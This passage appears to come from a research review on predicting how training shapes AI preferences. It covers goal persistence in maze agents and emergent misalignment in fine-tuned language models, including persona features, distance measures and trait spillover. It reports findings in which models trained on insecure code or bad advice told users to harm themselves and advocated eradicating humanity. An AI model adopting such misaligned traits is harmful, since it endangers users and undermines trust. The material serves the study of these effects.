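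| Object | After the first stage | After both stages | Both goals at once | Last goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Blue cross | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red ring | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Blue ring | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

In a maze with both crosses, the simulated agent would reach the red cross, its older goal, 46 per cent of the time and the blue one 39 per cent, even though its most recent training rewarded only the blue cross.

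The example also shows why the order of training matters only when goals share a feature. If the second goal were a blue ring, its value would start at zero, and the second stage would not change the red cross's value. Reversing the two stages would give the same final values.

The formula oddly implies that more training on a goal can weaken the agent's preference for it. If the agent returned to the red cross for a third stage, the entropy term would lower that object's value from 1.16 to 1. The blue cross would drop to 0.87, and with further alternation the errors would shrink by a fifth at each switch, until both crosses were worth about 1. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound on how much a linear model trained by repeated projection forgets earlier tasks, and the bound shrinks as the model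 cycles through the tasks more times. Brown and Young's agents had at most two stages, so it is unknown whether alternating goals would even out an agent's preferences in this way.

### Blocking in animals

The same pattern occurs in Pavlovian conditioning, in which animals learn that a cue predicts an outcome. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then starts sounding a tone along with the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. *PALMS* (2026), which presents software for simulating such experiments, explains that the light already predicts the food, so there is little prediction error left to drive learning.

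The Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning expresses the idea as

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × cue's salience × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

The factor 1 − τv in latent policy gradients has the same role as the bracket. It depends on the value of the whole object, so when one feature already supplies most of that value, the others gain little. In the example, blue reached only 0.04 in the second stage because the cross had already supplied 0.8. An agent trained on the blue cross from the start would have given blue a value of 0.2.

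The first stage of the example corresponds to overshadowing, another known effect. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes it as what happens when two cues appear together from the beginning and each ends up weaker than it would alone. Red and cross split the target value in the same way.

Salience also affects how strong the blocking is. When *PALMS* simulated a more salient second cue, blocking appeared to weaken, and the maze formula gives the same pattern. When the two goals in the example share a shape, the new colour loses four fifths of the value it would otherwise have had, but the new shape loses only one fifth when the goals share a colour, as with a red ring followed by a red cross.

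### What the fitted matrix contains

Brown and Young estimated S, τ and a starting value for the latent numbers from the agents' choices, for a total of 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a target value of 1.43, at which the simulated agent would reach a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

The diagonal of SSᵀ gives the following strengths for the features used in training.

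| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Shapes are stronger than colours on average, but red and blue are both stronger than the diamond. A forecaster who knew only that these agents favour shape would have been wrong about the agent trained on the red diamond.

From the full matrix, we can calculate how much of a goal's value transfers to other objects after one stage of training. The calculation assumes that the latent numbers start at zero, although the fitted starting value is slightly negative.

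| Training goal | A ring of the same colour | A blue object of the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Black cross | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The calculation reproduces the general pattern, in which crosses matter more than red, red matters slightly more than diamonds, and black hardly matters. For the red diamond, it suggests that choices would be more evenly split than Brown and Young observed.

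The off-diagonal entries show that the networks' similarities can differ from ours. The fitted similarity between diamonds and hollow diamonds is almost exactly zero, although a person would probably expect an agent trained on diamonds to pursue hollow diamonds as well. Diamonds are more similar to circles (1.28), and hollow diamonds to rings (0.73). The networks may be responding to whether a shape is filled in, which is easier to detect than its outline when each object is only 16 pixels wide.

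### Comparison with rival models

To test the method, Brown and Young compared it with four variations. One treats the training stages as simultaneous, and another uses only the last stage. A third allows no interaction between features in S, and the fourth adds a separate value for each pair of features, such as "red and cross", but keeps S diagonal.

They measured the difference between the observed probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) and the predicted ones by

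loss = sum over outcomes of observed × log(observed / predicted)

A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The first column of results is for agents left out of the fitting. For the second column, the researchers fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and predicted agents with two. For the third, they fitted the models to agents trained without distractors and predicted agents trained with them.

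| Model | Held-out agents | One stage, then two | No distractors, then distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No interaction between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

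The latent policy gradients model had the lowest loss in every test, but on held-out agents it barely beat the model that ignores training order. Knowing everything an agent has trained on helps a forecaster a lot, and also knowing the order usually adds very little. Brown and Young acknowledge that order accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

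This fits the earlier example, where the forecast that ignored order was much closer to the full forecast than the one based only on the last goal was. Order should also matter for only some pairs of goals. Of the 11 other objects an agent could train on, six share neither colour nor shape with its first goal. The comparison on held-out agents also includes agents trained in a single stage, for which order cannot matter.

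The test on two-stage agents is more informative, because the model was fitted only to one-stage agents, whose data could not show how two stages combine. Its loss was still 51 per cent lower than that of uniform guessing, compared with 47 per cent lower for the model that ignores order. This is evidence that the projection formula describes something real about how preferences build up.

The method correctly identified the preferred object 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent when it ignored order and 77.3 per cent when it used only the last stage. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which agents reached neither object, these figures fell to 79.0, 78.6 and 71.7 per cent. The lower figures are probably fairer to compare with the 89.73 per cent for Elo scores, which also concerned only the choice between two objects. All these percentages come from agents included in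 the fitting, but they are unlikely to be much too high because the loss was almost the same for held-out agents.

None of these tests held out a feature. Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix's row for green to choices involving green objects. The method can therefore predict how agents with a new training history will treat familiar test objects, but not how they will treat a yellow triangle, because the matrix has no entry for one.

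### Using a distractor to change the goal

Distractors give developers some control over which feature an agent learns. When the maze contains one, the change in w is proportional to

(1 − p_goal) × Sᵀφ_goal − p_distractor × Sᵀφ_distractor

Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross. In the simplified version of the model, training raises the value of red and lowers the value of blue. The net push on the value of the cross shape is the difference between these two effects, 1 − p_goal − p_distractor, which is the probability that the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent reliably reaches one of the two objects, the cross shape stops gaining value and the agent learns mainly about colour, even though shape is more salient. The distractor works like the levels in which reaching the coin and reaching the wall require different moves.

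### One seed for each agent

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. Their argument is reasonable for averages, such as the strength of shape relative to colour, but less convincing for individual agents, because nobody knows how much an agent's preferences would change if the same training were repeated with a different seed.

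Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' preferences can change a lot. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler version of Langosco and colleagues' maze, varying only the random seed. As in the original experiment, most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

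The likely explanation is that computers store colour images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that happens to detect the yellow line through the green channel will also pursue a green line. It may seem to prefer the shape when it is following a colour.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much unexplained. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, they found rare outliers, including one capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

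If Brown and Young's agents vary this much, some of the remaining error in the forecasts is random, and no description of the training history could remove it. Training several agents on each history would show how much of the error is random. The seed results also make it risky to assume that other systems favour shape over colour. Brown and Young attribute that pattern to convolutional networks, and in the experiments with yellow lines, the agents usually followed colour. A forecaster would need to estimate a new saliency matrix for each type of network, and perhaps for each way of drawing the objects.

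### Values that add up cannot express a relation

In latent policy gradients, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Brown and Young measured how much this assumption raises the loss. Adding up feature values fitted to each agent's observed behaviour gave a loss of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object had a separate value. Some of that difference may come from the extra parameters fitting noise. But adding pairs of features to the version of the model with a diagonal S also reduced its loss on held-out agents, from 0.179 to 0.164, so the agents probably responded to some combinations as well as to single features.

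For red crosses, the cost is small. For the invoice assistant, the assumption rules out the rule that the company wants. Suppose there are two managers, A and B, and an invoice's value is the sum of one number for its approver and another for its payee. Then

value(A approves, B is paid) + value(B approves, A is paid) = value(A approves, A is paid) + value(B approves, B is paid)

Both sides add up the same four numbers, so the two self-approved invoices have the same total value as the two properly approved ones. At least one self-approved invoice must therefore have a value no lower than the average of the properly approved pair, so no choice of numbers can make both properly approved invoices attractive and both self-approved invoices unattractive.

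Values for pairs of features would solve the problem for these two managers, but a third manager would need new values. The forecaster could instead add the feature "the approver is the payee", which would express the relation directly, but someone has to think of it first. If the feature never appears in training, the formula changes its value only through its similarities to other features, and the forecaster would have to know those similarities already.

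### From mazes to language models

Brown and Young tested one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* identifies scaling up to language models as the main uncertainty. It notes that simple models of choice already describe some language model preferences reasonably well. Nobody has directly shown that training information alone can predict how those preferences develop, or that such predictions extend to new training pipelines. The agenda proposes starting with training that gives a model a certain character, then having the model choose between pairs of values, much as the maze agents chose between objects.

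Persistence and blocking may depend on conditions that differ between mazes and language models. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), language models trained on one kind of text and then on another, such as English followed by code. Keeping a little of the earlier data in the second stage prevented some models from learning the later data, even though the later data made up the majority of that stage and the models had enough capacity to learn it. When the second stage contained none of the earlier data, some models forgot what they had learned in the first. The maze agents kept their old preferences even without any of the earlier data in later training. The language-model experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model's goals would persist or fade in the same way.

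## How far a trained trait spreads to new prompts and domains

Brown and Young could describe every object in their mazes by its colour and shape. Nobody has such a list of features for the questions people ask a language model, so predicting where a trait learned in fine-tuning will appear is harder. A trait is a behavioural tendency, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering users. A trait trained on one topic may stay within that topic or spread to unrelated conversations.

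### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

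*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that after training on 6,000 examples, a model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which was required to exclude gibberish.

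Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the flaws in the code can't explain the spread by themselves.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice. In one dataset, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies instead.

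A trained trait can spread unevenly to new prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report harmlessness scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on insecure code. The model's average score fell from 97 to 80 out of 100 on a question about making a quick buck, but only from 100 to 99 on a question about a dinner party.

Models also differ. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and calculated how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the training used up:

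shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may reflect the training method more than the model itself, because the method left much of the model's unusual design unchanged. Model size had no clear relationship with the shift.

### Distance from the training prompts

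Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would bring out the misbehaviour. They measured how close each prompt's activations were to those of the training prompts, using the model from before the harmful fine-tuning.

At each layer, or stage of processing, a language model represents a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers. Li and colleagues recorded this list at the last token of every training prompt, a token being a word or part of one. The average of these lists is the centroid, which represents the training set as a single point. The distance of a new prompt x from the training set is then

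distance(x) = 1 − (a(x) · μ) / (|a(x)| × |μ|)

where a(x) is the list of activations for x, μ is the centroid, and the bars denote length. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a public collection, as test prompts. They told a small model to answer them as an evil assistant and kept the 822 that drew clearly harmful responses, which excluded requests that are hard to answer harmfully. They then fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.4 scored how harmful each answer was.

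The models gave less harmful answers to prompts farther from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the 12 settings. It averaged −0.07 for the same models before the harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning caused the pattern.

This resembles the similarity half of the similarity-coverage model, except that Osherson and colleagues compared a new case with the premise most like it, while Li and colleagues compare it with the average of all the training prompts. Using the average is reasonable for a dataset about one topic. But if a dataset mixed medical questions with programming tasks, the average would lie somewhere between them, and a medical question could seem far from the training data even though the data contained many like it.

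### How much the correlation shows

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the result for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts at similar distances.

They also reported the best layer for each model, which they could identify only after seeing the results, whereas a forecaster has to choose a layer beforehand. A poor choice may weaken the prediction only modestly, because the correlation was present across many layers. The measure of distance matters too. For one Gemma model trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign, because that model's activations differ much more in length than in direction.

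GPT-5.4's scores are another source of error. When Li and colleagues scored 200 responses by hand, the rank correlation with GPT-5.4 was 0.60, and a comparison using two other language models gave about the same figure. They consider this reliable enough, but it leaves a lot of disagreement about individual answers. Random errors would tend to hide a relationship with distance, but GPT-5.4 could also create one if it were systematically harsher on some kinds of answer.

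The most serious problem is that some requests leave more room for harm than others. A poem can be about almost anything, but a request to translate a sentence into French leaves little choice in what to write. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended every prompt was. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. Distance might therefore have predicted harmfulness in those settings partly because the closer prompts left more freedom in how to respond.

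For insecure code, they found no strong relationship of this kind, yet distance still predicted harmfulness. This is the best evidence that distance is predictive in its own right. It is unclear how much distance adds to the prediction for the advice datasets. Comparing equally open-ended prompts would be the obvious way to find out.

In its main form, the measure uses the training prompts but not the responses, so a dataset of good medical advice and one of bad medical advice have the same centroid if the questions are the same. Domingues and colleagues trained models on such matched pairs for 12 of their 13 datasets, and the versions with good responses produced almost no misalignment. Distance can indicate where a trait is likely to appear, but even with a perfect ranking of prompts, a forecaster must look at the responses to know which trait it will be.

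### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues noticed that the three advice datasets resemble the questions in the usual tests for emergent misalignment, while insecure code doesn't. To measure the effect of format, they rewrote training examples in a different format but kept the content. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function named preferred_music_style(), which returns the sentence from the original answer. They similarly turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into answers to questions about programming.

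Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that training on advice produces more misalignment than training on the same content written as code.

Format is a low-level feature, in the sense used for the invoices. Changing the format made a difference, so the abstract content of the training data was not all that mattered. But data that look like code still produced appreciable misalignment in conversation, which would not have happened if only format mattered. A forecast therefore needs to consider overlap in both low-level features and abstract content.

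However, the experiment doesn't isolate format perfectly, because rewriting advice as code changes the relation between the speaker and the person affected as well as the layout. Someone who gives a patient bad advice may hurt that patient, but a function that returns the same words isn't addressing a patient. Researchers could isolate format by keeping the conversation and changing only the punctuation, headings or order of the parts.

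Format also affected how similar the models were internally. Earlier research had found that models misaligned by different datasets share a direction in their activations. Researchers can find this direction by comparing the average activations for misaligned and aligned responses. Li and colleagues repeated this analysis with a wider range of datasets. In the table, 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

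| Training datasets compared | Model | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

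By this measure, bad medical advice was more similar to a taste for bad music than to the same medical advice written as code. The difference also affected behaviour. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing that model's own direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

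Other measurements suggest more shared structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their importance for misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were at the same locations in every fine-tuned model it examined. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because models can use some of the same components and still write to different directions.

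### When rewording defeats distance

A useful forecast should also work when someone words the same question differently. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of the eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end, then sampled 30 answers to each variant. The added tokens hardly changed the meaning, but the average harmfulness of the answers varied across variants by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. They also tested 100 paraphrases.

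Distance from the centroid barely predicted harmfulness in three models, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.07 across the two kinds of rewording.

One likely reason is that distance from the centroid doesn't capture direction. Two prompts can be equally far from it but on opposite sides, and the trait may be strong on one side and weak on the other. Prompts about very different subjects may differ enough in distance that this matters little, but variants of a single question are all at similar distances, so direction matters more.

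To recover the direction, Li and colleagues fitted a list of weights w to the 822 prompts. They chose the weights that made the following as small as possible:

average of [(a(x) − μ) · w − harmfulness(x)]² + α × |w|²

The first part is the error in predicting harmfulness from a prompt's position relative to the centroid. The second penalizes large weights, which would fit noise, and α sets the strength of that penalty. These tests used activations averaged over the words of the response instead of those at the last token of the prompt.

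The fitted direction correlated with harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. This is a clear improvement, and the predictor worked on a kind of change that Li and colleagues had not used to fit it. But it requires harmfulness scores from the model after the harmful fine-tuning, while the original distance requires only the training prompts and the model before fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use the fitted direction to find dangerous wordings for an existing fine-tuned model, but not to decide whether to fine-tune a model.

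The sensitivity to wording also limits any forecast about a topic. If a stray token can change the average answer this much, then a forecast like "the model will be safe on medical questions" holds only for particular ways of asking them.

### Predicting individual questions

Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions. They used 1,414 general questions of the kind people ask chatbots and 320 questions designed to test harmfulness, and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each. The models had 32 billion parameters and were trained on risky financial advice or insecure code.

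They described each question by comparing its activations with 150 random directions:

feature j of question i = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is the list of activations for the question, taken from the model just before fine-tuning, and dⱼ is one of the directions. They then used Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, to predict harmlessness after fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the predictions explained for questions not used in the fitting.

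| Training data and test questions | Activations at the last token | Activations averaged over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, general questions | 39% | 44% |
| Financial advice, harmfulness questions | 49% | 52% |
| Insecure code, harmfulness questions | 38% | 22% |

Across all the tests, the predictions explained roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. Predicting the average score every time was typically off by 24 to 27 points out of 100, and the predictions reduced that error by 3 to 8 points. Even the best predictions were therefore typically off by more than 16 points.

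These percentages are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' correlation, whose square is about 0.5, because that correlation is between averages of up to 20 prompts. The regression also had an advantage, since Zhang and colleagues fitted it to scores from the same fine-tuned model. Their evidence shows that activations before training contain information about later misbehaviour, but to use that information, a developer would first have to train the model and score some of its answers.

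The regression also doesn't include the training data, so it may partly identify questions on which any weakened model would do badly. Scores after fine-tuning did correlate with those of the original pre-trained model, which had never had safety training (0.30 on average). But different training datasets produced different patterns across questions, so the questions alone don't determine the result.

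Zhang and colleagues also found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' activations vary, then calculated how much of each test prompt's activations lies along them. This comes closer to measuring coverage than distance from a centroid does, because it accounts for the spread of the training set. At a middle layer, it explained 84 per cent of the variation in how closely the shift in a test prompt's activations matched the shift in those of the training prompts, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. At the last layer, the training directions explained only 26 per cent. These results concern changes in activations, and predicting harmful answers from them takes a further step.

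### Does training select a character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training refines one character, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they recommend asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on that example should make the assistant more like that character in other situations too.

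This resembles the Bayesian models of human induction, with characters as the hypotheses. In an invented example with only three characters, a helpful expert writes insecure code without being asked 0.1 per cent of the time, a careless programmer 30 per cent and a malicious one 60 per cent. All three would write it for a security course if asked.

| Character | Before training | After one insecure program | After five | After any number written for a course |
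|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 97% | 7% | 0% | 97% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 46% | 94% | 1% |

A malicious programmer probably has other bad intentions, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads beyond code. The last column would explain why the security course made such a difference. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting the same way. In this technique, developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that complying no longer suggests malice.

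Studies of activations provide some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared models before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. One, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. OpenAI reports that misaligned reasoning models occasionally described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

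In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features made aligned models misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for a model's representation of character before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations must have come from the description. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code, lay along similar directions, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001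 for random directions.

When Nadaf removed these persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

However, the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, so Nadaf may have prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour at all, not just from spreading it. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the trained model had other ways to produce it or the method was weaker at that stage.

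The security-course comparison also failed to replicate in this model. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small.

### Objections to the persona explanation

Li and colleagues argue that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere, not mainly on prompts similar to its training data. They compared fine-tuned models with the same models prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table shows results for four models on all 2,000 sampled requests.

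| How the model became harmful | Average harmfulness | Average correlation with distance | Range over the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| An instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 17.5 | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

Harmfulness consistently decreased with distance after fine-tuning, but not with an instruction to be evil. This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a villainous persona in every conversation. But the instruction is present in every conversation, while fine-tuning teaches the model to misbehave in response to particular prompts, so a persona learned through fine-tuning could be stronger in situations that resemble the training data. The averages also hide large differences between models. Under the evil instruction, the correlation between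 distance and harmfulness was strongly negative in one model and strongly positive in another.

The responses in the training data may therefore suggest what kind of character the model learns, while distance from the training prompts may predict where that character will appear. Combining the persona and distance accounts in this way would fit most of this evidence, but it would be less simple than the claim that training selects one character.

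*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) objects that persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can explain all of the model's behaviour. It can also be hard to tell which character the data suggest. After training on records of clerks paying self-approved bills, the invoice assistant might become more like a careless clerk, a corrupt one, or an honest one whose company allows such payments. Each would behave differently in other situations. A forecaster needs a way to judge how likely each character is before training, because otherwise the theory can fit almost any outcome afterwards.

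Forgetting is another possible explanation, since fine-tuning may partly erase the effects of earlier safety training. The correlation of 0.30 with the pre-trained model's scores is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, though they don't seem to suggest a bad character. But forgetting doesn't explain why Domingues and colleagues' matched good responses had almost no effect.

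Domingues and colleagues say that researchers have not settled which explanation is right, partly because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods. To decide between them, researchers would need to make predictions from each explanation, then train the same models on the same data.

### From the training domain to a new one

A developer who has already trained a model can measure how strongly it shows a trait in the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use this measurement to predict the rate in another domain. They adapted the line that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, replacing accuracy with the share of answers that show a trait:

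Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a point on the bell curve. The slope β determines how much the trait increases in the new domain as it increases in the training domain. The intercept α sets the rate in the new domain when the rate in the training domain is 50 per cent. To avoid infinite values when none or all of the answers show the trait, Mukherjee and colleagues calculate each rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k of n answers show it.

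The researchers studied unsafe advice and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one domain, such as medical advice, and then asked them questions about others, such as cooking or home repairs. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of a million. For one model, they also varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings.

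For each pair of domains, the results from all five models fell close to one line. In the 14 pairs in the main results, the lines explained at least 90 per cent of the variation. The figure was 97 per cent for unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, hardly changed the slope. They could weaken the trait in the new domain, but mainly by weakening it in the training domain.

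This makes "how much a model has learned" more precise. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the model fitted its training data better, and that changing the training schedule didn't avoid this. Similarly, halving the learning rate may reduce misalignment only because the model learns less.

### Predictions for models left out of the fit

A line drawn through all the results is not yet a forecast. Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, giving it only the fifth model's rates in the training domain. They scored these predictions by

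R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors of the held-out model's own average)

A perfect prediction scores 1. A negative score means that the line did worse than a constant equal to the model's own average.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² for a held-out model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R² for a held-out model family | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Negative scores for held-out models | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
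| Median error for held-out models, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

The predictions were useful but much less precise than the pooled lines suggest. The pooled data included learning rates from too small to teach the trait to large enough to teach it thoroughly, and such a wide range makes it easier for a line to fit well. An error of 10 points also matters more when the true rate is low. A developer couldn't use this method to tell whether 1 or 5 per cent of answers will be dangerous.

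OLMo-3-7B is an example of a model that departs from the line. Its slope for unsafe advice spreading from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A forecast based on those four would have predicted much more spread as OLMo learned the trait.

The measured rate of unsafe advice also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. The study's main judge classified 25.4 per cent of a large set of answers as unsafe, compared with 4.3 per cent under the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues. The results followed a line under either definition, but anyone using such a line to predict one rate from another needs to measure both the same way.

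The method also covers less than the word "domain" may suggest. All the tests of unsafe advice used requests for advice, so the subject changed but the format and the relation between user and assistant stayed much the same. Going from insecure code to a conversation about world domination is a larger change, which these lines don't predict. As with image classifiers, using the method in a new domain also requires measurements from other models in that domain.

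### Training only some of the layers

Most training choices did not change the slope, but the choice of which layers to train could. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains. Between medicine and home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

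A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread, because the lines can cross. The table uses two invented lines with an intercept of −0.5.

| Rate in the training domain | New domain, slope 0.6 | New domain, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 46% |
| 98% | 76% | 62% |

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared models whose rates of showing the trait in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the trait's rate in the new domain by a median of 2 percentage points. But when the models had learned the trait well, showing it at least 50 per cent of the time in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

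Sycophancy appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that the new domains are effectively not new. That seems plausible, since agreeing with whatever the user believes requires little knowledge of the subject, whereas unsafe medical advice and unsafe wiring advice require different facts.

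Nobody has explained the effect of layers on unsafe advice. If the early layers held a general representation of unsafe behaviour, adding that representation to their activations should have been especially effective. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried adding it at different layers of one model, it worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

Training only the last layers may also limit how far useful skills spread. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes. A developer who uses this method to contain a bad trait should therefore check whether it also limits the spread of what the model usefully learned.

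## How training one trait changes others

Training one trait can change others that nobody meant to train. For example, a model that learns to be more cooperative may become more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects, which they call spillover, for 24 traits and compared several ways of forecasting them.

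### Twenty-four traits in three models

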